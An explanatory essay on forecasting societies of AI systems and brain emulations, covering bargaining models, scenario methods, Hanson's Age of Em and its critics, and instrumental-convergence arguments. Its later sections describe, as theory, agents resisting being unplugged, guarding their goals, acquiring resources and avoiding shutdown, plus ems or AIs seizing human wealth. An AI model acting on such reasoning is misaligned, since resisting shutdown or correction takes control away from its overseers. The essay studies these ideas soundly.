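# Forecasting societies of agents whose values, powers and organisation are unknown

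## Why values, powers and organisation matter to a forecast

Some long-term forecasts concern societies whose members are not human beings as they are today. The members may be AI systems, or they may be emulations, which are programs that reproduce the working of a particular human brain and so behave like that person. Analysts call these members agents, a term for anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. A person is an agent, and for most purposes so is a firm. Nobody has encountered most of the agents in these forecasts, and forecasters lack three kinds of facts about them. Their values are what they want for its own sake. Their powers are their capabilities, including their intelligence, speed, resources and ability to copy themselves. Their organisation covers the groups they form, the government over them and the agreements that bind them.

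The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The usual contrast is a multipolar world, which Katja Grace (2015), in *Multipolar AI workshop with Robin Hanson*, describes as one that continues to contain many similarly influential agents instead of a single winner. Knowing which of the two to expect would still leave most of a society's organisation unknown because, as Bostrom points out, a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals.

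Ordinary social forecasters can take values, powers and organisation largely for granted. An economist estimating how much less people will drive after a rise in fuel tax can assume that drivers care about money, that no driver could overpower all the others, and that ten thousand drivers are ten thousand separate people. These assumptions are safe because people share a biology, differ little in ability, and live under courts, markets and tax offices with long records. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a space of all possible minds in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us because we have only ever compared them with other people.

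Much of social life depends on these shared facts. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart derives the rules that any lasting society must contain from a few truisms about people. They can kill one another, so they need rules against violence. No individual is strong enough to dominate the rest for long, so everyone has a reason to accept mutual restraint. People are altruistic enough to keep such rules, but not altruistic enough to do without them. Food and shelter are scarce, so there must be some form of property. The derivation assumes that people want to go on living. Hart insisted that these facts are contingent, and that people might one day stop being vulnerable to each other. An emulation with a spare copy on another continent would already be much less vulnerable, and an AI system need not care about its own survival except as a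 means to something else.

### Dividing 100 units of energy

Two agents have to divide 100 units of energy. They are alike: each wants as much energy as it can get, and neither can coerce the other. Each writes down a claim in secret, and both get what they claimed if the total is no more than 100. Otherwise both get nothing. Self-interest alone does not lead to the equal split that most people would guess. Claims of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own claim, since claiming more would leave it with nothing and claiming less would get it less. But 60 and 40 is also an equilibrium for the same reason, as is 99 and 1. The only reason to favour 50 each is that the agents are alike, which stops being true as soon as their values, powers or organisation change.

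Agents' values can affect how they divide resources. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and one can do everything it wants with 10 and has no use for more. It takes 10, the other takes 90, and neither has grounds for complaint. David Hume considered the extreme case in *Of Justice*. He argued that if nature met every want in full, nobody would ever have thought of property, since there is no point in dividing up goods when everyone already has more than enough.

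The split also depends on the agents' powers. Suppose both agents care only about how many units they get on average, and one can attack, with an 80% chance of seizing all 100 units and a 20% chance of losing them all to its rival. An attack is then worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 units to the stronger agent and 20 to the weaker. The stronger will accept nothing below 80 and the weaker has no reason to concede more, so they settle at 80 and 20 without a fight. If fighting would destroy 10 of the units, an attack is worth only 72 to the stronger and 18 to the weaker, and both prefer any peaceful split that gives the stronger between 72 and 82. Hume imagined an extreme case in which rational creatures live among humans but are too weak ever to resist. They would hold their possessions only by human permission, and he doubted that this arrangement could be called society.

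To see how organisation matters, suppose the two agents are copies of one program, both working to compute as many digits of pi as possible. Neither cares which of them gets the energy, so it goes wherever it yields the most digits. All 100 units might go to the copy with better hardware, or 50 to each if the machines are identical and waste power when they run hard. Hume also described a case like this, in which universal benevolence makes every man "a second self to another" and neighbours see no reason to mark the boundary between their fields. Copying alone does not produce this result. Two copies of a selfish person would each want the energy for themselves, and would be back to bargaining over 50 each. The copies of the program pool their energy because they want the digits computed, whichever copy does it. The example therefore changes the agents' values as well as their organisation,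 which shows that a forecaster cannot always consider the unknowns one at a time.

Values and powers interact in the same way. Suppose the agent with an 80% chance of seizing everything needs only 10 units. An attack would have an 80% chance of getting it those units, while a deal would get them for certain, so it takes the deal. An analyst who knew the agent's strength but not what it wanted would have predicted that it would get 80 units, which is 70 too many.

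### Forecasts, scenarios and models

The energy example is a model, a set of explicit assumptions from which results are calculated. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so events can count against it, but the model makes no such claim. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, offered without a likelihood. Exercises like the energy example fit another of the report's categories, the "artificial experiment", which an analyst builds without regard to plausibility in order to study a process or convey an insight.

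The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) builds five futures from six uncertainties, including how capable AI will become, whether it will act as intended, and how few companies and countries will control its development. These three correspond roughly to powers, values and organisation. When the office first used this method in 2023, it gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The analysts discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. Likelihood was not a criterion. The inclusion of an AI "take-off" among the five scenarios of 2026 therefore doesn't mean it has a one-in-five chance, and the office gives no odds for any of them.

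Not everyone uses the word "scenario" so strictly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. Its stated goal was "predictive accuracy", which makes it a forecast in narrative form. 2027 was the most likely single year in the writers' estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later. Several of them then published a second long story, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. They present it as a recommendation and explicitly not as a prediction. The two stories look much alike, so it helps to check whether a scenario was meant as a prediction before faulting its writers for getting the future wrong.

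Adding detail to a forecast makes it less likely to be true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said that vague statements are more likely to be true but that working a story through in detail yields specific hypotheses. If a story makes ten independent claims and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten hold is about 11%, so a detailed scenario can be very likely false as a whole even when each of its claims is probably true.

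Modellers usually discard detail by sorting agents into types. A type is a class of agents that the model treats as having the same values, powers and beliefs. In a population of a billion, all the agents that need only 10 units might form one type and all the insatiable ones another, so the modeller can reason about two types instead of a billion agents. This simplification works only if the differences within each type don't affect the result.

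These tools can be useful without singling out one future. Bostrom (2007) argues in *The Future of Humanity* that predictability is a matter of degree, and that an analyst has some of it if they can exclude even one scenario or have grounds for thinking one outcome more likely than another. The version of the energy example with a costly fight, for instance, does not settle the split, but on its assumptions the stronger agent will not accept less than 72. Predictability also does not always fall with distance in time. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position after one hour is unpredictable, but who will predictably have reached her destination after five.

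### Predicting an agent nobody has met

An agent's actions may reveal its powers, but its values are harder to see, and Bostrom argues that intelligence is a poor guide to them. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle and with few exceptions, an agent of any given intelligence could have any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends, which an agent could apply to counting the grains of sand on a beach as easily as to curing diseases. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself would not stay intelligent for long.

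One objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and come to want it. Bostrom grants that there may be moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, but replies that an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom's reply works largely because he defines intelligence so narrowly, and it leaves open whether the systems people actually build will have the missing faculty. The thesis is also only about which agents are possible, so a forecaster still has to work out which are likely.

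Bostrom describes three ways to predict what an AI system will pursue. One relies on the competence of its designers. If engineers can reliably give a system the goal they choose, then anyone who knows who will build it and what they will want from it can predict what it will pursue. This method works only if engineers have that ability, and in 2026 the Government Office for Science still considered it an open question whether AI will remain controllable and act as its makers intend.

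The second route is inheritance from a human template, and it suits emulations best. A faithful copy of a person's brain should start out with that person's motives, and it might keep some of them even after upgrades made it far more intelligent. The economist Robin Hanson's detailed picture of an emulation society relies on this. Bostrom cautions that the copying process, or later operation and enhancement, could easily corrupt the values.

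The remaining route needs the least information. Some reasons for action hold for almost any goal, a thesis that Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. For instance, an agent that wants anything from the future usually has a reason to still exist then. These predictions are more reliable for more intelligent agents, which are more likely to notice the reasons that apply to them. But they concern only the means to an agent's goals. In the energy example, an analyst could use them to predict that both agents want energy, but not that one of them stops at 10 units.

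All three routes lead to the motives of a single agent, but forecasting a society also requires knowing how its agents are organised. Bostrom remarks that software agents able to swap memories and download skills might resemble a "functional soup" more than a collection of distinct persons. A forecaster could know the goals of every part of such a society and still not know how many parties there were to a bargain, or who could enforce it.

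### What analysts want to know

On 26 January 2015 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, held a workshop with Hanson on multipolar futures. Grace said its aim was to find concrete research projects. The workshop led to AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which is a good guide to what people hope to learn from such forecasts. Participants asked what AI systems would value in a world without a single winner, and whether those values would stay fixed while human values kept changing. They also asked how far the values that prevail at the start would shape the long run, and whether competition would favour agents that pursue goals over other designs.

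Several of the questions concern what would happen to humans. In a simple economic model, people who own capital when AI arrives become very rich. The participants wondered whether these owners could keep their wealth while much faster minds lived through what would feel like aeons, and proposed looking at past expropriations for evidence. As in the energy problem, but on a larger scale, the answer depends on how much the other agents want, whether they could take it, and whether any institution would stop them.

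Agents' powers could also affect institutions that people now take for granted. One vote per person works tolerably when a new voter takes about eighteen years to raise. AI Impacts notes that the rule may become destructive and unstable where anyone with money can quickly and cheaply create more agents, since a rich faction could create enough voters to win a majority. Agents might also have options that humans lack. The participants asked whether programs could enforce deals between two parties and do nothing else, and whether an agent might prove facts about its own source code and so make promises that others could check. If so, agreements that fail among humans for lack of trust could hold among machines, and a forecast that assumed human rates of broken promises would go wrong.

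Analysts have responded in six main ways to not knowing the agents' values, powers and organisation. Some treat the agents as people and apply the findings of economics and the other social sciences. Others assume only that the agents are rational, and work out what a competent agent would do in pursuit of almost any goal. Many make the problem solvable by modelling only one agent, two agents or a handful of types. Some study competition, asking which agents would keep or multiply their resources and so come to outnumber the rest. Others set motives aside and reason from constraints, such as physical limits, that bind every agent whatever it wants. Some conclude that forecasting such societies is hopeless.

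## Assuming the agents are like people

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016, revised and expanded in 2018) is the fullest attempt to forecast a society by treating its agents as people. It describes a world where emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work, and covers their wages, cities, wars, marriages and swear words.

Emulations, or ems, are the easiest agents to treat this way. To make one, engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record which cells connect to which, then run computer models of those cells with the same connections. In a talk about the book, Hanson said you would have to convince a new em that it was an em, because it would remember being human a moment before.

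Copying a brain would determine an em's initial values and skills, but not how ems organise themselves. To predict that, Hanson relies on what social scientists have found about how people form firms, families and governments.

Many critics doubted that findings about humans would apply to software minds such as ems. In *Social Science Critics*, Hanson replies that economic theories already work reasonably well in very different countries and for people who lived thousands of years ago. He adds that formal economic models describe agents far stranger than ems, because those agents are selfish and strategic, never forget anything and never make mistakes. He argues that if such models can teach us about people, they can also teach us about ems. In *My Questions For Bryan*, he points out that nobody has data from the future, so forecasters have to rely only on theories drawn from the past.

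### How Hanson builds the scenario

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, and that anyone with spare hardware can copy them and run them faster or slower. He also assumes that engineers understand brains too poorly to redesign them usefully, and can make only a limited set of small adjustments, which he calls tweaks. He defends this assumption by pointing out that the brain is a huge, complex system, and that evolution never favoured brains that were easy to understand or modify. Finally, he assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which leaves ems plenty of work.

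Hanson then asks what widely accepted theories imply about one area of life after another. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, quotes a typical case in his *Book Review*. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest, so people need to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day, with breaks no more than an hour or two apart. Ems have human brains and would tire at the same rate. An employer who can copy a rested em therefore has a reason to divide work into tasks of about an hour, give each to a fresh copy, and then end or retire the copy. Hanson calls these short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work.

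Some results combine psychology with physics. Ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality as long as signals arrive faster than they can react. If a person takes a tenth of a second to react, an em running at 1,000 times human speed takes a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so a signal can make a round trip between ems up to 15 kilometres apart, which matches Hanson's estimate of how close ems of that speed need to be.

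When theory leaves several possibilities open, Hanson picks the most likely one if it stands out, and otherwise the simplest to analyse. He usually assumes, for example, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. This assumption makes the later steps manageable, and his conclusions about wages depend on it, but its simplicity is no evidence that it is true.

The last step is to combine the results into one consistent picture, often using the conclusion of one argument as a premise of the next. For example, ems can meet in virtual reality without travelling, so traffic congestion no longer limits the size of cities, and most ems end up in a few enormous ones. Big cities suggest fewer small wars and more big ones. An error in the argument about cities would therefore also undermine this reason for believing the conclusion about wars.

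Hanson wants critics to grant his premises, however unlikely they find them, and judge his hundreds of forecasts by whether they follow from consensus theory. Critics can apply that test today, but it measures only how well Hanson reasoned. A forecast could pass it and still turn out false because the consensus theory was wrong about brain emulations.

### Why wages would fall to the cost of hardware

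Suppose it costs $10 a day to rent the hardware and utilities for one em, and an em programmer earns $100 a day. Anyone who makes another copy of the programmer makes a profit of $90 a day, so people make more copies. The copies compete for the same jobs and the wage drops to $60, then to $30, where a new copy still earns three times what it costs. Copying remains profitable until the wage falls to about $10.

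If engineers had scanned only one good programmer, she could keep wages from falling by allowing only a few copies of herself. Once they have scanned a second who is just as good, each can win the other's customers by accepting slightly less. Even if most people refused to work for $11 a day, wages could still fall that low, because one capable person who agreed could fill every vacancy with copies. An employer hiring humans would soon run out of capable people willing to work for that and have to raise the offer.

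Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs as ems and 1,000 useful tweaks are available. In the example, that means $10 to $40 a day.

How much an em could rest would depend on where its wage fell in that range, because its working hours also have to pay for the hardware it uses while resting. An em earning four times its running cost could cover its bills by working a quarter of the time, while one earning 1% above cost could afford almost no rest. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day, which requires an hourly wage of at least twice the hourly running cost. Spurs spend little time resting, and he estimates that using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three. A *Book review* on the blog Bayesian Investor discusses whether wages would be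 1% or 50% above subsistence, interprets Hanson as hinting at 50%, and raises the concern that short summaries of the book will hide the difference.

Even the poorest ems need not be hungry, sick or in pain, because virtual comforts cost little. Hanson also points out that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans before the industrial era, lived near subsistence.

Little in this derivation depends on ems being human. It requires workers that are cheap to copy, competition among the people or ems who control the copying, enough candidates willing to work for little, and no effective agreement to limit copying. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could keep wages up, but thinks it would require a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. So even an analyst who knew everything about ems' motives would still need to know how they were organised to predict their wages.

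Cheap copying would also speed up growth, since factories could produce workers as quickly as machines. Hanson estimates that machine shops and factories today take one to three months to make machines equivalent to those they contain. He also extrapolates from the earlier jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, and gets a doubling time of between a week and a month. For the rest of the book he assumes the economy doubles every month.

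His fellow economist Bryan Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim". Caplan expects shortages of natural resources and obstacles as mundane as zoning laws to slow growth, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's annual growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that one could have used the same argument to rule out the earlier jumps. He is right that bottlenecks didn't prevent them, but two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and the figure of one month is better read as a working assumption than as a measurement.

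### A thousand clans

Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a "clan", and he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Alexander explains why with the example of a company that needs a thousand programmers. Today it has to hire a thousand different people, most of whom are not the best available. With ems, it could copy one brilliant, hard-working programmer a thousand times. Hanson expects the people whose copies fill the economy to be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions.

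In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson uses research on which traits go with productivity at work to infer what ems, or emulated human brains, would typically be like. He infers that they would tend to be conscientious, agreeable, married and religious, and to get up early. Members of a clan, who are all copies of the same person, would trust one another more than identical twins do, so he expects clans to borrow money, bear legal liability and take part in politics as units.

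With so few originals, individual quirks might not average out. Suppose one person in ten would withdraw their savings from a bank on hearing a certain rumour. Of a million unrelated depositors, almost exactly 100,000 will withdraw, and the bank can prepare for that. If the depositors are instead copies of three people, in equal numbers, and copies always react alike, there is a 73% chance that none of them withdraw and a 27% chance that at least a third withdraw at once.

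The effect is milder with more clans. With 300 of equal size, the share who withdraw would usually be between about 7% and 13%, and with 1,000 between 8% and 12%. But clans may differ in size, and a city or profession might draw most of its workers from a handful of them. Copies would diverge with experience, which would make them react less uniformly. Ems could consult long records of how Johns behave, but an analyst today doesn't know who John is and has to rely on averages over people who may be very different from him.

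### Hanson's odds

Hanson puts the chance of the scenario coming true as written at much less than one in a thousand, in a passage that the futurist Anders Sandberg quotes in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. But he claims the analysis would be useful in many similar futures. He expects it to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming that they do.

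These odds are modest for a book that makes hundreds of forecasts. They are also hard to check, because people could disagree about whether the book had usefully informed a given situation. Alexander accepts that Hanson is not explicitly overconfident, but finds the level of detail odd for someone so uncertain. He is also unconvinced by the successful past forecasts that Hanson cites as encouragement.

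### Who would be copied

Caplan (2016) objects that consensus theories are not enough even to start, because "the entire analysis hinges on which people get emulated" and there is no standard theory of that. He expects the makers of emulations to choose the most "robot-like" humans they can find, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. In that case, he says, at least 90% of Hanson's details are wrong. He ranked Hanson at the 20th percentile of social scientists for accuracy, but at the 99th for the number of forecasts.

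Hanson replies that workers have already varied greatly in how long they work and how submissive they are. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and we still understand them by analogy with people today. He thinks we could understand somewhat more docile ems in the same way. He also lists results that he thinks don't depend on docility, including low wages, fast growth, huge cities and the use of spurs.

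Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages to see how much depended on docility. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan took them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and concluded that Hanson was 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson went through the 23 passages Caplan had picked. He set aside four because Caplan had either not judged the forecast itself or, in Hanson's view, misread it. Of the other 19, Caplan accepted 7 and rejected 12 (63%). Half of the rejections came from his belief that ems would be robot-like. Without that belief, he would have rejected 6 of the 19, just under a third.

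By Hanson's own count, about a third of the forecasts in the sample depend on a single assumption about the ems' character. This is far less than Caplan's 90%, but more than one would expect from Hanson's remark that he couldn't see most of the details depending on it. The sample is small and omits the chapters on physics, where personality matters least. There are also no ems to check the forecasts against, so the two men were measuring only how far they agreed.

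Caplan thinks ems would be slaves as well as docile. He argues that neither most people nor the law would see them as human. He describes how an owner might exploit this by running a few dozen copies of a worker with their lives at stake, seeing how much they could accomplish, and then threatening every later copy with horrible pain for doing worse.

Hanson answers that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour, and that the best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates by torture. He also argues that slavery would bring in little money. An owner gains only the difference between a free worker's wage and a slave's upkeep, which is $1 if ems earn $11 and cost $10 to run. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment for their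 copies or die against their will.

Hanson asked Caplan for evidence that robot-like workers or tortured slaves are the most productive in modern jobs. Caplan gave no specific citations but pointed him to the literature on the economics of slavery. Hanson read up on it and still found no rationale for Caplan's view, although Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, responded that some of Hanson's statements about that literature were wrong. Hanson has the better evidence about modern work, but nearly all of it concerns people who are free to leave. Caplan had already pointed out that free workers would quit if an employer tried to motivate them with pain. Ems might not be able to quit, so the absence of torture in today's offices is weak evidence about how ems would be treated.

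Caplan also argued that human-like ems would be dangerous. Hanson hopes that ordinary people could live off their investments as the retirees of the em world, protected by the same laws and financial systems that ems rely on, just as workers today don't kill retirees and take their property. But fast ems would live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over a human year, or roughly 100 generations, would be about 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. The analogy with retirees may be sound for any one generation and still give humans little protection, because it would have to hold for about 100 generations in a row.

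### Whether ems would stay human

Alexander mostly accepts that ems would begin as recognisable people, but expects them to end up "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". Stimulants already help people concentrate, and some antidepressants suppress sexual desire. Physical side effects limit how far doctors can go with such drugs, but ems have no bodies. Engineers could alter one small region of an em's brain, restore a backup if the change went badly, and run controlled trials on thousands of copies of the same subject. Employers might even control their workers' reward centres, so that ems would want to think only about the task at hand.

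Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human traits are. These traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects competition to repair and repurpose them rather than strip them out, as Alexander expects. Breaks raise productivity even in highly motivated workers. People whose minds wander neglect the immediate task but can notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who are better at office politics, and love and sex help people form and maintain relationships. Hanson adds that Alexander, who wrote long essays while working full-time as a psychiatrist, is just the kind of person who would be worth copying unchanged in the em economy.

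This is a good reason to think that crude changes would fail. It is a weaker reason to think that small, accumulating changes would, and Hanson's own wage result suggests that owners would have a strong incentive to make them. If ems cost $10 a day to run and earn $11, a tweak that produced the same work for $9 would let its owner undercut everyone else. A commenter on Hanson's reply made much the same point about an em that used 10% less processing power.

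Hanson therefore has to argue that useful redesigns would arrive slowly. He expects the age of em to last only a year or two of calendar time, but at the typical em speed of 1,000 times human speed, ems would have one or two thousand years for research. Rafal Smigrodzki, one of the critics Hanson quotes in *Social Science Critics*, found it implausible that minds able to study themselves and test changes on millions of copies would leave their basic structure alone. J. Storrs Hall, another of those critics, saw why Hanson would want the assumption, because the findings of social science all still apply only if brains can be copied but not modified. Hanson repeats that brains are hard to redesign and adds that modest changes would leave most social science intact, but this answer becomes harder to defend the longer the era lasts for the ems themselves.

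### How far social science can reach

Sandberg's doubt would remain even if ems stayed exactly as human as Hanson assumes. He writes that expertise in a subject is often very different from the expertise needed to reason about its future, and that economists mostly study the existing economy. They can say something useful about ems only where they have found reliable universal rules. He grants that the social sciences contain more such rules than outsiders believe, but thinks there may be too few to constrain the possibilities.

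Other critics in *Social Science Critics* raised related doubts. Jonathan Cowie thought findings about biological creatures would not readily translate to what is, in effect, machine code. John Walker pointed out that we know nothing about what living as an em is like. Lance Fortnow thought Hanson's ems were more rational than the humans they were supposed to copy.

Hanson's general reply, about models full of selfish, flawless strategists, doesn't fully answer Sandberg. Economists know which of those models are useful because they have compared them with how real people behave and kept the ones that fit. Nobody can yet make that comparison for ems, so we can't infer from the models' success with humans which of them would work for other agents.

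The reply also defends some chapters better than others. If economics works for any rational agent, the argument about wages should hold even if ems are quite unlike us, but the arguments about marriage and religion may not. One commenter on *Social Science Critics* expected economics to describe extraterrestrials, but did not expect them to form couples or take leisure. For those topics, Hanson has to rely on the claim that ems are copies of human brains, which Alexander and Smigrodzki dispute.

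Sandberg proposes testing how fragile the scenario is by starting from Hanson's baseline and looking for the smallest change in assumptions that would radically alter the outcome. Analysts might ask, for instance, what it would take to make ems' lives precious or to make change slow. An enforceable limit on copying would be enough to radically alter the outcome for wages.

### After AI came first

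Hanson's assumption that ems would arrive while other AI was less than halfway to human ability was wrong. In the book he relied on informal conversations with AI researchers, who told him that their fields had covered only 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At that rate the rest would take centuries. Alexander, who was right about the order of arrival, objected that researchers in formal surveys gave estimates of under 50 years, and that engineers usually build a technology before anyone understands the biological version, as they did with aircraft and birds.

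Hanson (2026) presented the scenario again in *The Age of EM*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. He had already argued in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that the scenario would remain relevant even if other AI did much of the work and ems earned only 10% of world income. For that to hold, somebody must still build ems eventually, and ems must find jobs that AI systems cannot do more cheaply.

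Hanson has also applied much of the reasoning to AI itself. In *AI is Acceleration*, a post from February 2026, he says that recent events have not taught us much more about AI's social impact. He argues that wages have risen over the past few centuries because people got much better at producing wealth but not at producing more people. AI systems are easy to multiply, so once they can replace nearly all human labour, he expects human wages to fall to the cost of running an AI system, which is well below what a human needs to live on. He advises people to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs.

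This part of the method transfers well because the wage argument doesn't require the workers to be human. Sandberg had similarly said in his review that the economic consequences of copyable labour seem much the same for ems and AI. The prediction still depends on AI being able to do almost every job and on nobody limiting the number of copies.

The psychological half of the method needs a different justification, since no AI system is a copy of a particular brain. Hanson offers one in *Beware Othering AIs* (September 2026). He argues that culture is what makes humans special, and that we are making AI systems "in our own image" and giving them that culture. He compares them to children, who may need discipline at first but can eventually join civilisation as free adults. In *AI is Acceleration*, he calls them literally our descendants and says they will inherit many of our features, change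 their values as earlier descendants did, and win conflicts with their human ancestors.

An AI system that inherits human culture is less certain to behave like a human than a copy of a human brain would be. Children who absorb a culture also have human brains, with human fears and attachments, while an AI system may acquire the culture without those fears and attachments. But researchers can already test the claim that AI systems resemble us by putting AI agents through experiments designed for people, whereas they can't yet test the claims in *The Age of Em*.

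## Assuming the agents are rational, whatever they want

An analyst who doubts that future agents will resemble people can instead assume just that they will be good at getting what they want. The analyst can then leave their values unspecified and rely on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that the same few means are useful for almost any goal.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He expects advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns to stay out of trouble, not because they feel an urge to.

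Omohundro also gives a reason to expect agents to be rational. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person would keep driving in circles, burning fuel and getting nowhere by their own standards. A theorem in economics shows that an agent can rule out all such losses only if it acts as though it gave every outcome a score and chose the action with the highest expected score. Competition and natural selection remove only the mistakes that someone is currently exploiting, but a system that can inspect and rewrite itself could remove the others in advance. Bostrom doubts that it would always do this, because an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or refuses to bet, loses little from inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them.

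### Survival, stable goals, self-improvement and resources

Omohundro's main example is a robot that wants only to play chess. Even without a fear of death, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it cannot play chess while it is switched off. But Bostrom argues that a chess program able to leave an exact copy running would lose little by being deleted, so it has more reason to preserve its goal than any particular machine or program.

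An agent has reason to protect its goals because a change to them affects everything it does afterwards. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. That change is a disaster by the standards of the agent's original goal.

Sometimes, though, an agent does better by changing its goals. For example, it might miss a profitable deal because its partner expects it to cheat. Bostrom suggests that it could rewrite itself to value promise-keeping for its own sake, and let the partner verify the change. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher version, in which an agent makes itself want revenge even when it loses by taking it, and advertises this to deter attackers. Bostrom also says an agent might change its goals because others want it to, because it already wished to become more compassionate, or because a rarely needed part of its goals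 takes up too much storage.

The case for self-improvement is that a better algorithm helps with everything an agent does from then on. Omohundro thinks an agent's makers would struggle to stop it from improving itself. If they gave it a revulsion at editing its own code, it might build another system to run the improved code. Bostrom sees more exceptions, because becoming more intelligent takes time and energy, and an agent with good advisers may not need to. An agent's need for intelligence can also fall. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

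Space, matter and energy are useful for almost any project, and Bostrom argues that even an agent with modest goals can have reason to acquire more of them. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could always use extra resources to count them again. One that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences for it, and might reach that matter by launching a single self-copying probe. But this argument assumes technology that makes resources easy to collect and use, and it works best for an agent without rivals. Bostrom writes that other powerful agents complicate all these predictions in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

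### Counting the goals that favour an option

These arguments depend heavily on the phrase "almost any goal", which a small example can make exact. An agent can go left to outcome A, or right to a choice of B, C or D. An analyst who knows nothing about the agent's values draws a value for each outcome independently from the same distribution. All four outcomes are then equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the favourite is on the right three times in four.

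Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove more general results of this kind. In their model, an agent moves through a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and a policy is optimal if no other earns more. Later rewards may count for less, so the model multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Write R(s) for the reward in state s, and V*(s, γ) for the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from s. The power of state s is

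POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E means the average over the reward functions that the analyst considers possible. In words, a state gives an agent power if the agent could do well from there whatever it turned out to want. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect the state it is already in, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent keeps its chosen outcome for good. The left branch has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the right branch has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

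There are infinitely many possible goals, so "most goals" also needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, list every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count how many favour each action. If the four outcomes in the example are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 rearrangements. The agent should go left in the 6 that assign 4 to A, and right in the other 18. The notation x ≥most y means that for every starting reward function, x beats y in at least as many rearrangements as y beats x.

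Now take two actions, a and a′, that lead to separate regions. Suppose that swapping the labels of some states would turn everything the agent could do after a′ into part of what it could do after a. Then for every γ,

P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal)

and a similar inequality holds for power. The proof pairs up the rearrangements. Swapping the values of A and B turns any case where left is best into one where right is best, so left can never win the count. The pairing by itself guarantees only that right does at least as well. Right wins by three to one in the example because A could swap with any of three outcomes.

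Shutdown is usually a single state that an agent can never leave, while an agent that keeps running can end up in many states. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

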